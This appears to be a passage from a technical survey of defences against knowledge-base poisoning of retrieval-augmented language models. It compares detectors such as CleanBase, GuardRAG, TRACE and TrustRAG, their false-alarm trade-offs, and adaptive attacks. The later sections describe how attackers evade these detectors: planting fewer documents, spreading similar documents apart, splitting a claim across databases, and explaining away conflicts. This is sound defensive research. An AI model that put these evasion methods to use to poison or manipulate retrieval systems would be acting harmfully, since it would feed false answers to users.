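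When a collection has a known structure, a detector can use that structure instead of a learned graph. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) protect a collection of 60 rules for a military control system. The rules fall into three categories, and a legitimate rule normally resembles the others in its category. The planted rules mix the vocabulary of all three so that the system retrieves them for almost any request.

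Their defence combines two tests. One learns the region that legitimate embeddings occupy and flags any rule that falls outside it. The other measures how a rule's similarity is spread across the members of the three categories. The defence removes any rule that fails either test. In the experiments, no poisoned rule reached the language model, even when a quarter of the collection was poisoned, and the check took only 7 milliseconds. But the method depends heavily on its setting. A legitimate rule that covered all three categories could look poisoned, and most document collections are not organised this neatly.

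### Five signals and a trust score

*Trustworthy RAG* uses fixed rules to combine single-document and relational signals. Three of its five signals come from each document alone: phrases such as instructions to ignore earlier text, odd formatting or repetition, and contradictions between the document's two halves. The other two are contradictions between pairs of documents and embeddings far from the average of the retrieved set.

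Contradictions between pairs can implicate innocent documents. If one poisoned document contradicts four benign ones, each benign document also has a contradiction against it. *Trustworthy RAG* limits the scope of this check so that a single poisoned document can't raise the poison scores of its clean neighbours. It also weights each document's poison score $P_i$ by its similarity to the question, $s_i$:

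$$P=\sum_i \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}P_i$$

A suspicious document that barely relates to the question therefore has little effect on the score for the set. The system then combines *P* with two other measures into a trust score:

$$T=0.4F+0.35C+0.25(1-P)$$

*F* measures how well the documents support the answer, and *C* measures how consistent they are with each other. The system flags any answer with *T* below 0.5. The poison score *P* can lower *T* by at most 0.25, so when *P* exceeds 0.70, the system also multiplies *T* by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.6 as *P* rises from 0.70 to 1. For example, if *T* is 0.59 and *P* is 0.9, the final score is 0.43 and the system flags the answer.

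The tests used 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, once with a clean collection and once with 30% of the documents poisoned. This gave about 15 poisoned cases and 85 clean ones per run:

| Attack | Poisoned cases caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 100% | 94% |
| Added contradiction | 53% | 89% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20% | 100% |
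| Changed names or numbers | 0% | No alarms raised |
| Mixture of all four | 40% | 100% |

The system caught attacks that leave visible traces and missed subtle changes to facts. The percentages are rough because there were so few poisoned cases. The 40% for the mixture is six cases out of 15, with a plausible range of about 20% to 64%.

On the same mixture, the five signals alone caught eight cases and raised two false alarms, while the full trust score caught six with no false alarms. Both versions made nine errors out of 100, so adding the other measures made the system flag less often without improving its overall accuracy.

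The reported poison scores averaged about 0.99 when the attack added instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. If only one of five equally relevant documents scored 0.99 and the others scored 0.1, *P* would be 0.28, too low to trigger the extra reduction. Either most of the retrieved documents scored high, though the guard should prevent this for clean documents, or the software does more than the formula describes.

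The guard also doesn't prevent every kind of spillover. The tests counted a question as clean if its own source document was clean, so an alarm counted as false even when retrieval had returned a poisoned document on a related subject. The weighting reduces these alarms but doesn't eliminate them.

The system did not transfer well. On FEVER its accuracy was 73%, compared with 85% for trusting everything. It also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean TruthfulQA cases when the answering model was Qwen 3.5, because that model's hedging phrases, such as "based on the provided context", made the documents appear to support the answer less strongly. In a collection of 40 secure-coding rules, by contrast, it caught 58% of changed names and numbers, because those changes conflicted with other rules. Contradictions between documents can therefore reveal a subtle edit if other documents in the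 collection conflict with it.

### Influential words that recur

TRACE looks for words that strongly influence the answering model in several documents at once. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure the influence of a token by

$$\left\|\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\right\|_2$$

where $x_i$ is the token's vector and *y* is the text "Yes, the answer is:". The value is large if a small change to the token would strongly affect how likely the model is to write that text. GMTP uses a similar calculation to find the tokens that affect retrieval.

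TRACE first takes the five most influential tokens from each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins adjacent tokens into phrases and keeps the phrases that recur in a minimum number of documents. It then repeats the calculation with each remaining phrase as *y*, keeping the top three tokens per document. If any of these tokens recur in enough documents, TRACE flags the whole set of documents. The recurring words often reveal the answer the attacker wants.

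Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on black-box PoisonedRAG-style attacks with five planted documents and five retrieved documents. At its most sensitive setting, which requires a phrase to appear in three documents and then a token to appear in two, TRACE caught more than 90% of attacks with nearly every model. It found part of the attacker's answer in about 90% of cases on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and in at least 70% on HotpotQA. With Llama-3.1-8B, the check took just over a second per question.

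A stricter setting requires a phrase to appear in four documents and then a token to appear in three. Averaged over three models, it caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean sets. The false alarm rate rose to 73% when punctuation was not excluded.

TRACE's main weakness is that honest documents also repeat their answer. In the eight-document example, "Lalo Schifrin" could be an influential phrase in five documents and "John Williams" in three. A rule that requires four documents would then keep only "Lalo Schifrin", the correct answer, and TRACE might raise an alarm about it.

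The second stage removes many such cases. At the stricter setting, it reduced the share of clean questions flagged because of the correct answer from 13.1% to 5.3%. Chen and colleagues also selected 17 harder clean sets, in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. Across three models, TRACE raised false alarms 39% of the time, and most of those alarms named the correct answer. The test is small, but it shows that strong influence on the model does not reliably distinguish planted agreement from genuine agreement.

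TRACE also becomes less sensitive when the attacker plants fewer documents, and it can't detect a single planted document because nothing recurs. Rephrasing the false answer in each document might also reduce its sensitivity, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

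## False alarms against missed documents

A more sensitive detector misses fewer poisoned documents but usually flags more benign ones. The best balance depends on how rare poisoned documents are and what happens to flagged documents. CleanBase shows the trade-off most clearly because Jin and colleagues varied its settings one at a time and measured both types of error.

### What each setting does

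The first setting is *k*, the number of nearest neighbours to which CleanBase links each document. Jin and colleagues tried five values from 5 to 100 on FiQA with black-box PoisonedRAG. As *k* rose, CleanBase missed fewer poisoned documents but flagged more benign ones. A larger *k* can include an attacker's other documents among a poisoned document's neighbours even when benign documents on the same topic are also close, but it also adds edges between benign documents. The extra neighbours are less similar, so they probably also lower the average edge weight and therefore the threshold τ.

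Raising *z*, the number of standard deviations above average an edge's weight must be for the edge to be kept, had the opposite effect. If edge weights followed a bell curve, 16% of edges would be kept at *z* = 1, 0.6% at 2.5 and 0.003% at 4. Jin and colleagues chose *k* = 10 and *z* = 2.5 partly from these results, which required knowing which documents were poisoned. A defender tuning CleanBase on a new collection would see the false alarms but not the missed documents.

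Requiring neighbours to choose each other roughly doubled the average share of poisoned documents missed, as an earlier section described, but the effect varied greatly between attacks. These are averages over the six collections:

| Attack | Benign flagged, either chooses the other | Poisoned missed, either chooses the other | Benign flagged, both must choose | Poisoned missed, both must choose |
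|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainest instruction | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 19.7% |
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 1.9% | 5.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| White-box PoisonedRAG | 1.9% | 34.2% | 1.8% | 34.2% |
| GASLITEing | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Phantom | 1.6% | 16.5% | 0.4% | 44.6% |

The stricter rule is better against GASLITEing, cutting false alarms by two-thirds without missing any poisoned documents. It also reduces false alarms against Phantom, but misses almost half of the poisoned documents. It is unclear why false alarms fall so much more for these two attacks than for the others, since the benign documents are the same for every attack.

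The 19.7% for plain instructions is suspiciously close to one document in five. The five documents for each question should be identical, so the cause may be a quirk of the software. If the search always returns the five copies in the same order and the program discards the first result as the document itself, the copy returned first never appears in another copy's list. The looser rule would still link that copy through its own list.

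The last setting is the minimum group size, which is three in both CleanBase and GuardRAG. With a minimum of two, a single strong edge would be enough to flag a document. If each benign document had ten edges, and each edge had an independent 0.6% chance of surviving, about 6% of benign documents would have at least one surviving edge. A minimum of four would avoid flagging benign groups of three, but it would also miss any attacker who planted only three documents.

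### Two bounds on the errors

Jin and colleagues also derive upper bounds on both error rates, for the version in which neighbours must choose each other. Suppose a collection has *n* benign documents and the attacker plants *m* documents for each of *t* questions. Let $p_b$ be the probability that two randomly chosen documents, not planted for the same question, are more similar than τ. The false positive rate (FPR) then satisfies

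$$\mathrm{FPR}\le T_1+T_2+T_3+\text{smaller terms}$$

with

$$T_1=1-(1-p_b)^{\binom{k}{2}},\qquad T_2=(k-1)\,\lambda e^{\lambda},\qquad T_3=\binom{M}{k}\,p_b^{\,k}$$

Here *M* = *n* + *mt* − 1 is the number of other documents in the collection, and $\lambda=mt\,p_b$ is the average number of planted documents whose similarity to a given benign document exceeds τ.

The first term covers a benign document whose neighbours are all benign. Its *k* neighbours form $\binom{k}{2}$ pairs, or 45 when *k* is 10, and a link between the two documents in any pair completes a clique of three. The second term covers benign documents linked to poisoned ones, so it grows with the number of planted documents. The third covers documents with enough strong links to fill their neighbour lists, and it grows steeply with the size of the collection.

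For Natural Questions, with 500 planted documents and *k* = 10, the first three terms add up to 0.05% if $p_b$ is one in ten million and 1.0% if it is one in a million. At two in a million, the total exceeds 100% and the bound is useless. Jin and colleagues point out that $p_b$ would be below 0.01 at *z* = 2.5 if similarities followed a bell curve, but a limit of 0.01 is thousands of times too high for the bound to be useful for a collection this large.

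A more basic problem is that the proof treats every similarity as an independent draw, but similarities between embeddings are not independent. If two documents each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to a third, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.80, yet under the proof's assumption they are linked only with probability $p_b$. Real benign documents form cliques far more easily than the proof assumes, so the true false positive rate can exceed this upper bound.

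For the other error, let $p_m$ be the probability that two documents planted for the same question are more similar than τ. If the attacker plants at least three documents per question, the false negative rate (FNR) satisfies

$$\mathrm{FNR}\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^6\,p_m^3$$

where

$$\varepsilon=\left(\frac{p_b}{\alpha}\right)^{r}\left(\frac{1-p_b}{1-\alpha}\right)^{N-r},\qquad r=k-m+2,\quad N=n+mt-m,\quad \alpha=\frac{r}{N}$$

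The cube appears because all three edges of a clique must be strong. ε is an upper bound on the chance that unrelated documents push a planted one out of another's neighbour list. The two documents on each edge must list each other, so the three edges need six listings, which explains the sixth power. The formula for ε also requires $p_b$ to be below α, which is about 2.6 in a million for Natural Questions.

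When $p_b$ is one in ten million, unrelated documents almost never take those places, and only $p_m$ matters. At one in a million, the bound is about 44% even if every pair of planted documents passes the threshold. A higher τ lowers $p_b$, which helps with both errors, but it also lowers $p_m$, which makes poisoned documents harder to catch.

This second bound is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts only one possible clique. If $p_m$ is 0.9 and neighbour lists aren't a problem, the bound is 27%. But with five planted documents, each belongs to six possible cliques of three. If the edges were independent, all six would fail to form only 0.9% of the time.

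### Why most flagged documents are benign

Almost everything that CleanBase removed from Natural Questions was benign, as noted earlier. It caught 452 of the 500 black-box PoisonedRAG documents, but it also flagged 1.8% of the 2,681,468 benign ones, or about 48,266. The share of flagged documents that were poisoned is therefore

$$\frac{452}{452+48{,}266}\approx0.9\%$$

The detector flagged 90.4% of poisoned documents and 1.8% of benign ones. Because there were about 5,400 benign documents for every poisoned one, only about 1 in 108 flagged documents was poisoned. At the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.017% for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

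Security researchers call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the warning to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting computer intrusions, and argues that people in the field still have no clear idea how low the false alarm rate needs to be.

The same calculation gives very different results for the six collections, assuming 500 planted documents in each:

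| Collection | Benign documents | Benign documents flagged | Poisoned documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 184,163 | 435 | 0.2% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 209,333 | 495 | 0.2% |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 48,266 | 452 | 0.9% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 461 | 478 | 51% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 95 | 470 | 83% |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 5 | 500 | 99% |

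CleanBase's results on the small collections look good partly because the attacker planted so many documents. Nearly 9% of the poisoned SciFact collection came from the attacker. An attacker targeting a single question would plant five documents. On FiQA, CleanBase would then flag about 461 benign documents to catch those five, so only 1% of flagged documents would be poisoned. If nobody had attacked Natural Questions, CleanBase would presumably still have flagged about 48,000 documents.

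### Whether the lost documents matter

Jin and colleagues accept that the number of wrongly flagged documents can be large, and reply that benign collections are redundant. If several documents contain the same fact, the system can lose one and still answer. They tested this with up to 500 untargeted questions per collection, measuring how often at least one relevant document reached the top five results. They then ran a harder test. They sampled up to 500 benign documents that CleanBase, PromptGuard or DataSentinel had wrongly flagged, had GPT-4o-mini write a question from each, and checked whether the system still retrieved the source document. The averages were:

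| Defence | Ordinary questions with a relevant document | Source document retrieved | Similarity of the answer to the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 93.8% | 83.4 |
| CleanBase | 65.7% | 85.0% | 82.8 |
| TrustRAG | 55.4% | 64.1% | 74.8 |
| PromptGuard | 60.3% | 10.3% | 73.8 |

(The last column, like the middle one, is for the questions written from flagged documents.)

CleanBase clearly does less damage than TrustRAG or PromptGuard, but the results on ordinary questions are weaker evidence of redundancy. Even if no fact appeared twice, removing a random 1.8% of the Natural Questions documents would lower the share of questions with a relevant document only from 52.2% to about 51.3%, a loss of about five questions out of 500. CleanBase lost none, which fits the redundancy argument, but a large loss was unlikely even without redundancy.

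In the harder test, most of the sampled documents were probably PromptGuard's false alarms, at least in the large collections, so many of the questions were about documents that CleanBase had kept. Even so, the share of source documents retrieved fell by almost nine percentage points on average, and from 95.2% to 80.8% on ArguAna.

The answers changed little, but the score used to measure this can miss errors. It compares the embeddings of two answers, so a wrong name in an otherwise correct sentence can still score highly. PromptGuard lost the source document for about nine in ten questions, but its score fell by only ten points.

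Redundancy can't make up for a deleted document if no other document contains the same fact. CleanBase flags only groups of similar documents, but even these can each contain different facts. Articles on small villages in one county may differ only in the name, the population and a date or two. Their embeddings could be close enough to form a clique, and deleting the clique would remove the only source for each village's population. The same could happen with dosage leaflets for related drugs or release notes for successive versions of a program.

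CleanBase removes every document in a clique, so if five pages state a fact in nearly the same words, it can delete all five. Keeping one document from each clique would preserve the fact when all the members agree, but it would also leave one poisoned document for each question the attacker targets.

### Tests without an attack

A single-document detector with a fixed threshold flags the same benign documents whether or not there is an attack, but a relational detector may flag different ones. For example, GuardRAG removes at most one cluster, which during an attack is usually the attacker's. Without an attack, any cluster it removes is benign. False positive rates measured during an attack can therefore understate the rate in ordinary use, when most questions retrieve no poisoned documents.

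Many evaluations don't measure false positives in either situation. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false positive rate for the threshold the defence would actually use. In their own comparison on four collections under attack, the rate was 5.7% for RAGDefender, 24.4% for TrustRAG's clustering stage and 42.0% for a contradiction graph modelled on ReliabilityRAG.

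RAGDefender did far worse in a test with no poisoned documents. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen and colleagues applied it to the top five results from a collection of two million Wikipedia documents. It removed about 79% of the benign documents, or almost four out of five for each question. When the key terms are widespread, as they would be in five results on the same subject, RAGDefender assumes that the larger cluster is the attacker's. It would therefore remove about this many documents if the clustering usually split the five documents four to one.

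When one of the five documents was poisoned, RAGDefender removed 61% to 63% of the benign documents and only 21% to 24% of the poisoned ones. Removing the same number of documents at random would have removed the poisoned one about 54% of the time.

Kim, Lee and Koo report much better results for RAGDefender without an attack. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell by 2% with Gemini and didn't measurably change with the other models. They also say that RAGDefender correctly identified the passage containing the answer 97% of the time. Both sets of results could be right. In Kim, Lee and Koo's test, each question came with one passage that answered it and four that were only loosely related, so RAGDefender could discard several passages without harming the answer. Discarding passages would be much more likely to harm the answer to a question that needs several sources.

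Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on three clean versions of the retrieved documents. The first was unchanged, the second had near-identical copies of correct passages, and the third had correct passages reworded:

| Retrieved documents | Correct answers | Benign documents removed | Removed per question as near-copies | Removed per question as a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 11.4% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
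| With near-identical copies | 90% | 27.2% | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| With reworded passages | 72% | 35.6% | 0.00 | 3.56 |

Near-identical copies did no harm because GuardRAG keeps the highest-ranked one. The reworded passages differed enough to avoid being removed as duplicates, but were similar enough to form a compact cluster close to the question, which GuardRAG scores as suspicious. It removed between three and four documents per question, and accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. Reworded copies of correct information are common, since news sites rewrite agency reports and reference sites rewrite one another's text. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that GuardRAG can misclassify honest agreement as coordination.

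### Swapping the labels

Better tuning can't fully solve this problem. In the eight-document example, the three poisoned documents are much more similar to one another than the five benign ones are. Now suppose instead that the three similar documents are benign rewordings of the same biography of Lalo Schifrin, and that the attacker planted the other five, deliberately giving each a different style and setting.

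If every similarity stays the same, including the similarities to the question, then the graph is identical. A detector that uses only the graph must treat both cases alike. If it removes the tight group with probability *r*, then

$$\Pr[\text{group removed}\mid\text{planted}]=\Pr[\text{group removed}\mid\text{honest}]=r$$

The earlier limit on single documents with identical features also applies to groups. GuardRAG removes the tight group, so it makes no errors in the original example, but with the labels swapped it removes every benign document and keeps every poisoned one. GRADA without its question penalty ranks the tight group first, so it fails in the original example and succeeds with the labels swapped. The contradiction graph doesn't show which group is poisoned either, because "Schifrin" and "Williams" contradict each other equally. ReliabilityRAG would keep the group of five in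 both cases.

A relational detector can still be useful if more tight groups are planted than honest, which depends on the collection. On Natural Questions, more than 99% of the documents that CleanBase found in tight groups were honest.

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, studied a similar problem as documents enter a collection. They compared groups of documents planted around one question with genuine uploads of several documents on a narrow topic. When the attacker matched the spread of a genuine upload, even their best trained classifier could barely distinguish the two. They also proved a limit for any test that uses only the documents and a fixed set of reference questions.

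### Information from outside the graph

Pathak and Sharma found that a detector can use users' questions to distinguish a planted group of documents from a genuine upload. A planted group clusters around a question that people ask, while a genuine upload covers its topic whether or not anyone asks about it. The detector can't see this difference when the documents arrive, so it has to wait until retrieval.

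The source of each document is another clue. Three pages by unconnected authors are better evidence than three pages from one account, even if their wording is similar. But an attacker can open several accounts, and Pathak and Sharma note that open collections often lack the identity checks needed to prevent this. A record of copying would also help with honest sources. If it showed that three sites had reworded one biography, a system could count them as one source instead of deleting them or counting them three times.

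Dates can reveal a group of pages that all appeared within a few days and dispute a long-stable fact, such as a composer credit from the 1960s, which should rarely change. After an election or a company takeover, it is normal for many new pages to contradict older ones, so dates are less informative for questions about facts that can change suddenly.

Search rank counts as outside information only when it reflects something like a site's long-standing reputation, not similarity to the question.

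TrustRAG uses the language model's memory, which is also outside information. However, *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) points out that this memory helps least when it doesn't contain the answer.

### Removing, downranking or reviewing

Whether to remove a flagged document depends on the probability *p* that it is poisoned and on the harm from each kind of mistake. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule from decision theory. Let ρ be the harm from letting a poisoned document through divided by the harm from blocking a benign one. Keeping the document has an expected cost of *p*ρ and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so removal is the better choice when

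$$p>\frac{1}{1+\rho}$$

About 0.9% of the documents that CleanBase flagged on Natural Questions were poisoned. Deleting all the flagged documents makes sense only if a poisoned document does at least 107 times as much harm as the loss of a benign one. That could be true in a medical system where most facts have several sources, but deletion is harder to justify for an archive of unique records. On FiQA, about half of the flagged documents were poisoned, so a poisoned document would only need to do about as much harm as the loss of a benign one.

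The rule needs a realistic value of *p*, and benchmarks are a poor source for one. Kumar and Sahaym found that their version of the rule changed no decisions in 12 of 26 test settings. In many benchmarks, the poisoned documents are so easy to recognise that nearly every threshold selects the same documents.

Downranking is less drastic than removal. *RAGuard* (2026), which is not the RAGuard filter described earlier, trains the retriever on artificial poisoned documents so that it ranks similar documents lower. A simpler method would subtract a penalty from the score of each flagged document. In the eight-document example, the poisoned documents have a similarity of 0.85 to the question and the benign ones 0.70. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the poisoned documents to 0.75, so they still rank above the benign ones. A penalty of 0.2 lowers them to 0.65, and the five benign documents take the top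 five places.

Penalizing a wrongly flagged document does less harm than deleting it. If all the village articles in a clique receive the same penalty, the article on the right village still ranks above the others, and the system can retrieve it when no unflagged document fits the question better. But a penalized poisoned document can be retrieved too. If the collection had only two benign documents on the composer, the three poisoned ones would still fill the remaining places.

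The third option is to ask a person. Kumar and Sahaym's scheme lets a filter pass a document, block it or send it for review, and only documents that pass reach the language model. A document awaiting review is therefore no more useful to the user than a blocked one, but the reviewer can still release it if the filter was wrong.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which covers malicious commands on computers, argues for tolerating more false alarms and having analysts sort through them, because missing an attack is worse. Its detectors had produced far more false alarms than expected.

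On Natural Questions, reviewing all 48,718 flagged documents at one minute each would take 812 hours, or nearly two hours for each poisoned document found. If PromptGuard's errors were unrelated to CleanBase's, running it on the flagged documents first would cut the list to about 17,800, of which almost 98% would still be benign. A minute may also be too short, since a reviewer who doesn't know the answer to a question, such as who wrote the *Mission: Impossible* theme, has to look it up in a source the attacker hasn't tampered with.

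It is more practical to review flagged documents as they arrive. If a collection gained 10,000 documents a day and CleanBase flagged 1.8% of them, a reviewer would have 180 to check, which would take three hours at the same speed. A reviewer can't check documents that a filter flags after retrieval, because the user is already waiting for the answer.

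## What happens when attackers adapt

Most of the results so far come from attacks that did not try to avoid the detector. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a relational detector, the attacker can try to change whichever property the graph depends on: the size of the planted group, the similarity within it, its distance from benign documents or how clearly it contradicts them. The change may weaken the attack, because the documents still have to reach the candidate set and mislead the language model.

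### Smaller groups

The simplest change is to plant fewer documents. Because CleanBase and GuardRAG act only on groups of at least three, one or two planted documents normally escape both, however similar they are. (Two could still be caught if a benign document were also very similar to both.)

A group of three planted documents is barely large enough for CleanBase to detect, because if a single edge is missing, all three go undetected. If each pair had an independent 80% chance of passing the threshold for an edge, CleanBase would catch the group only 51% of the time.

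Jin and colleagues found that CleanBase had no effect on FiQA when the attacker planted one or two documents per question. They point out that planting fewer documents also weakens the attack, since going from five to two lowered the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 42% to 29% when there was no defense. But in their main test, the ordinary five-document attack succeeded only 13% of the time on FiQA after CleanBase had cleaned the collection, so planting two documents instead would roughly double the attacker's success rate.

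*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in reverse with TrustRAG. CorruptRAG, which normally plants one document, succeeded 30% of the time on HotpotQA. With ten planted documents per question, its success rate fell to 8% because the documents formed a cluster.

Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, compared five attacks that each plant one document per question. Their own attack names the correct answer and dismisses it as a mistake. AuthChain, an earlier attack, cites invented authorities. These are the average success rates over six language models and three collections:

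| Attack | No defence | TrustRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one document | 53% | 50% | 19% |
| AuthChain | 67% | 44% | 19% |
| Direct instruction | 74% | 64% | 19% |
| CorruptRAG | 74% | 61% | 20% |
| DenialRAG | 76% | 44% | 18% |

Since clustering is weak against a single document, most of TrustRAG's protection here probably comes from its second stage, which uses the model's own knowledge. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that this stage may struggle when a document explains away the conflict with what the model knows. Their averages don't fit this suggestion well, since TrustRAG reduced DenialRAG's success more than any other attack's.

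With RobustRAG, the model reads each retrieved document in isolation, so the answers from the other four can outvote a single false one. The remaining success rates are nearly the same for all five attacks, which suggests that the wording of the planted document matters little under this defense.

Zhou and colleagues, who developed TrustRAG, found that attacks with one PoisonedRAG document succeeded against it 9% of the time, using Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 47% with the same model and dataset. They tested only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, and counted any reply containing the false answer as a success. Neither choice obviously explains such a large gap, so the two studies may have used different versions of TrustRAG.

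Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report success rates of 61% to 91% for a single document that presents the false answer as an update to established knowledge. They tested no defences, and their collections were very small. The Natural Questions collection held 100 planted documents and only 115 to 127 clean passages, so the attacker had written almost half of it. Success rates were lowest, at 61% to 63%, on MS-MARCO, where the collection held 9,139 clean passages.

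CleanBase and GuardRAG would not flag a lone document from any of these attacks, and GRADA could catch it only if it were less similar to the benign documents than they are to one another.

### Groups spread over several databases

An attacker can also split a false claim across documents so that none makes the whole case. Pereira, Maia and Praça (*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, 2026) spread each claim over five documents and tested 108 configurations with one or two databases. The poisoned documents were more likely to appear together in the model's prompt when the system retrieved more passages or when the attacker had poisoned both databases. Better retrievers and more varied clean databases could reduce the poisoned documents' influence.

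Pereira and colleagues found these documents harder to identify one at a time than those in a direct attack. Relational detectors are meant for this situation, but the experiments didn't include one. The five documents still concern the same question and share its main terms, so they may be close enough to form a group.

If the operator cleans each database separately, even identical planted documents can escape detection. CleanBase needs at least three documents to flag a group, so it misses four that are split evenly between two databases. A single graph covering both databases would contain the whole group. However, merging databases can cause false alarms, because if a harmless page appears in three of them, its copies form a clique.

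### Less similar documents

An attacker who wants to keep five documents can make them less alike. There is a limit to this, because documents that are all close to one question can't be arbitrarily far from one another. If *m* documents each have a cosine similarity of *c* to the question, the average similarity between them is at least

$$c^2-\frac{1-c^2}{m-1}$$

In the eight-document example, the three poisoned documents have a similarity of 0.85 to the question and 0.92 to one another. By the formula, their similarity to one another could be as low as 0.58, slightly below the 0.60 between benign documents. The attacker could therefore, in principle, make the poisoned documents no more alike than the benign ones without making them less similar to the question. If their similarity to the question were 0.95, the minimum would be 0.85, and the group would still stand out. Real text can't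 produce every possible embedding, so an attacker may not reach these minimums.

Jin and colleagues tested two adaptive versions of PoisonedRAG against CleanBase. The black-box attacker knew how CleanBase works but not its settings, and reworded the documents to make them differ. The white-box attacker knew everything about CleanBase and the RAG system. The averages over six collections were:

| Attack | Poisoned documents missed | Success without CleanBase | Success with CleanBase |
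|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, ordinary | 5.7% | 52.7% | 8.3% |
| Black-box, adapted | 20.3% | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| White-box, ordinary | 34.2% | 48.8% | 29.5% |
| White-box, adapted | 96.1% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

(For the ordinary attacks, the misses and the success rates with CleanBase come from the main test, where the undefended white-box attack succeeded 58.3% of the time.)

Rewording worked much better on some datasets than on others. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 41% of the reworded documents and the attack succeeded 52% of the time. On SciFact, CleanBase missed less than 1% of them. When the attacker was fully informed, CleanBase missed every planted document on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER.

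Jin and colleagues argue that CleanBase is robust because evading it makes an attack less successful. When the white-box attack was adapted to evade CleanBase, its undefended success rate fell from 48.8% to 38.7%. (Measured against the main test, the drop would be about 20 percentage points.) Much of this ten-point drop came from Natural Questions, where success fell from 90% to 60%. The planted documents' share of the retrieved results there also fell, from 97% to 53%, so moving the documents apart seems to have pushed many of them out of the top five. On FEVER, the adapted attack did slightly better than the ordinary one.

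Evading detection makes an attack less effective, but attackers still have reason to do it. Against CleanBase, adapting raised the white-box attacker's success rate from 29.5% to 37.3% and more than doubled the black-box attacker's. Once the white-box attacker had adapted, running CleanBase lowered the attack's success rate by only another 1.4 points. Nearly all of CleanBase's remaining value against this attacker therefore comes from the ten points of success the attacker loses by evading detection.

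These tests favoured the attacker in one respect, because CleanBase and the retriever used the same embedding model. Documents that are far apart in one model may be close together in another, so a defender could use a different model for detection and keep the choice private.

Jiao and colleagues ran two adaptive tests of GuardRAG on HotpotQA with Llama-2-13B. In one, the attacker split five planted documents into groups of three and two, with different content in each group. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without a defence and 6% with GuardRAG, the same as when the attacker didn't adapt.

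This is weaker evidence about divided groups than it seems. GuardRAG removes at most one cluster, so if the two groups had formed separate clusters, it could have removed no more than three of the five documents (60%). It removed 99%, so nearly all the documents must have ended up in one cluster despite the attacker's efforts.

In the other test, the attacker used feedback from GuardRAG to choose which documents to plant. GuardRAG then removed only 72% of the poisoned documents. The attack succeeded 23% of the time, and 64% of answers were correct, compared with 88% for the divided groups. With no defense, the attack succeeded 77% of the time, no less often than the ordinary black-box attack, so evading detection barely weakened it. GuardRAG still stopped most of the attacks, but the attacker could choose only from a small pool of passages and might have succeeded more often with a larger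 one.

Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG in a similar way. Their CamoDocs attack mixes the false claim with ordinary text on the topic and avoids copying the question. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded against TrustRAG 11.5% of the time when it did not try to spread its documents apart and 28.7% of the time when it did.

The change in similarity was small. Documents altered at random had an average similarity of about 0.90 to one another, and the attack succeeded 16% of the time. Documents altered to spread them apart averaged 0.84, and the attack succeeded 29% of the time. TrustRAG's similarity threshold in this experiment was 0.88, between the two averages.

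Changing the threshold may not help the defender. Jung and colleagues also used NeoQA, a benchmark about fictional events that a model can't answer from memory. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, compared with 3% when the model had no documents. Jung and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.10 to 0.99, and accuracy never rose above 13%.

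### Documents closer to benign text

GRADA and RAGSentinel depend on poisoned documents being unlike the benign ones. In the running example with one poisoned document and five benign ones, GRADA ranks the poisoned one last because its similarity to the others is only 0.40. If the attacker raised that similarity to 0.60, every pair would be equally similar and GRADA without its question penalty would give all six documents the same score.

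The penalty would still work. The poisoned document is closer to the question than the benign ones are, so each of its edges becomes 0.60 − 0.4 × (0.85 + 0.70), which is just below zero. To escape the penalty, the attacker would also have to lower the document's similarity to the question from 0.85 to about 0.70, and the document would then lose its advantage in retrieval.

CamoDocs shows how large that loss can be. Jung and colleagues compared it with a version that puts the question in front of each document. The table gives success rates with Llama-3.1-8B under TrustRAG and under a general outlier filter, one of the weakest defences in the experiment:

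| Collection | TrustRAG, without the question | TrustRAG, with the question | Outlier filter, without the question | Outlier filter, with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29% | 10% | 76% | 76% |
| Natural Questions | 9% | 9% | 42% | 71% |
| MS-MARCO | 16% | 18% | 25% | 70% |

On HotpotQA, leaving out the question did not lower the attack's success rate under the outlier filter and nearly tripled it under TrustRAG. On the other two collections, it lowered the success rate by 30 to 45 percentage points under the outlier filter and did not clearly raise it under TrustRAG. The ordinary black-box PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 6% to 12% of the time under TrustRAG.

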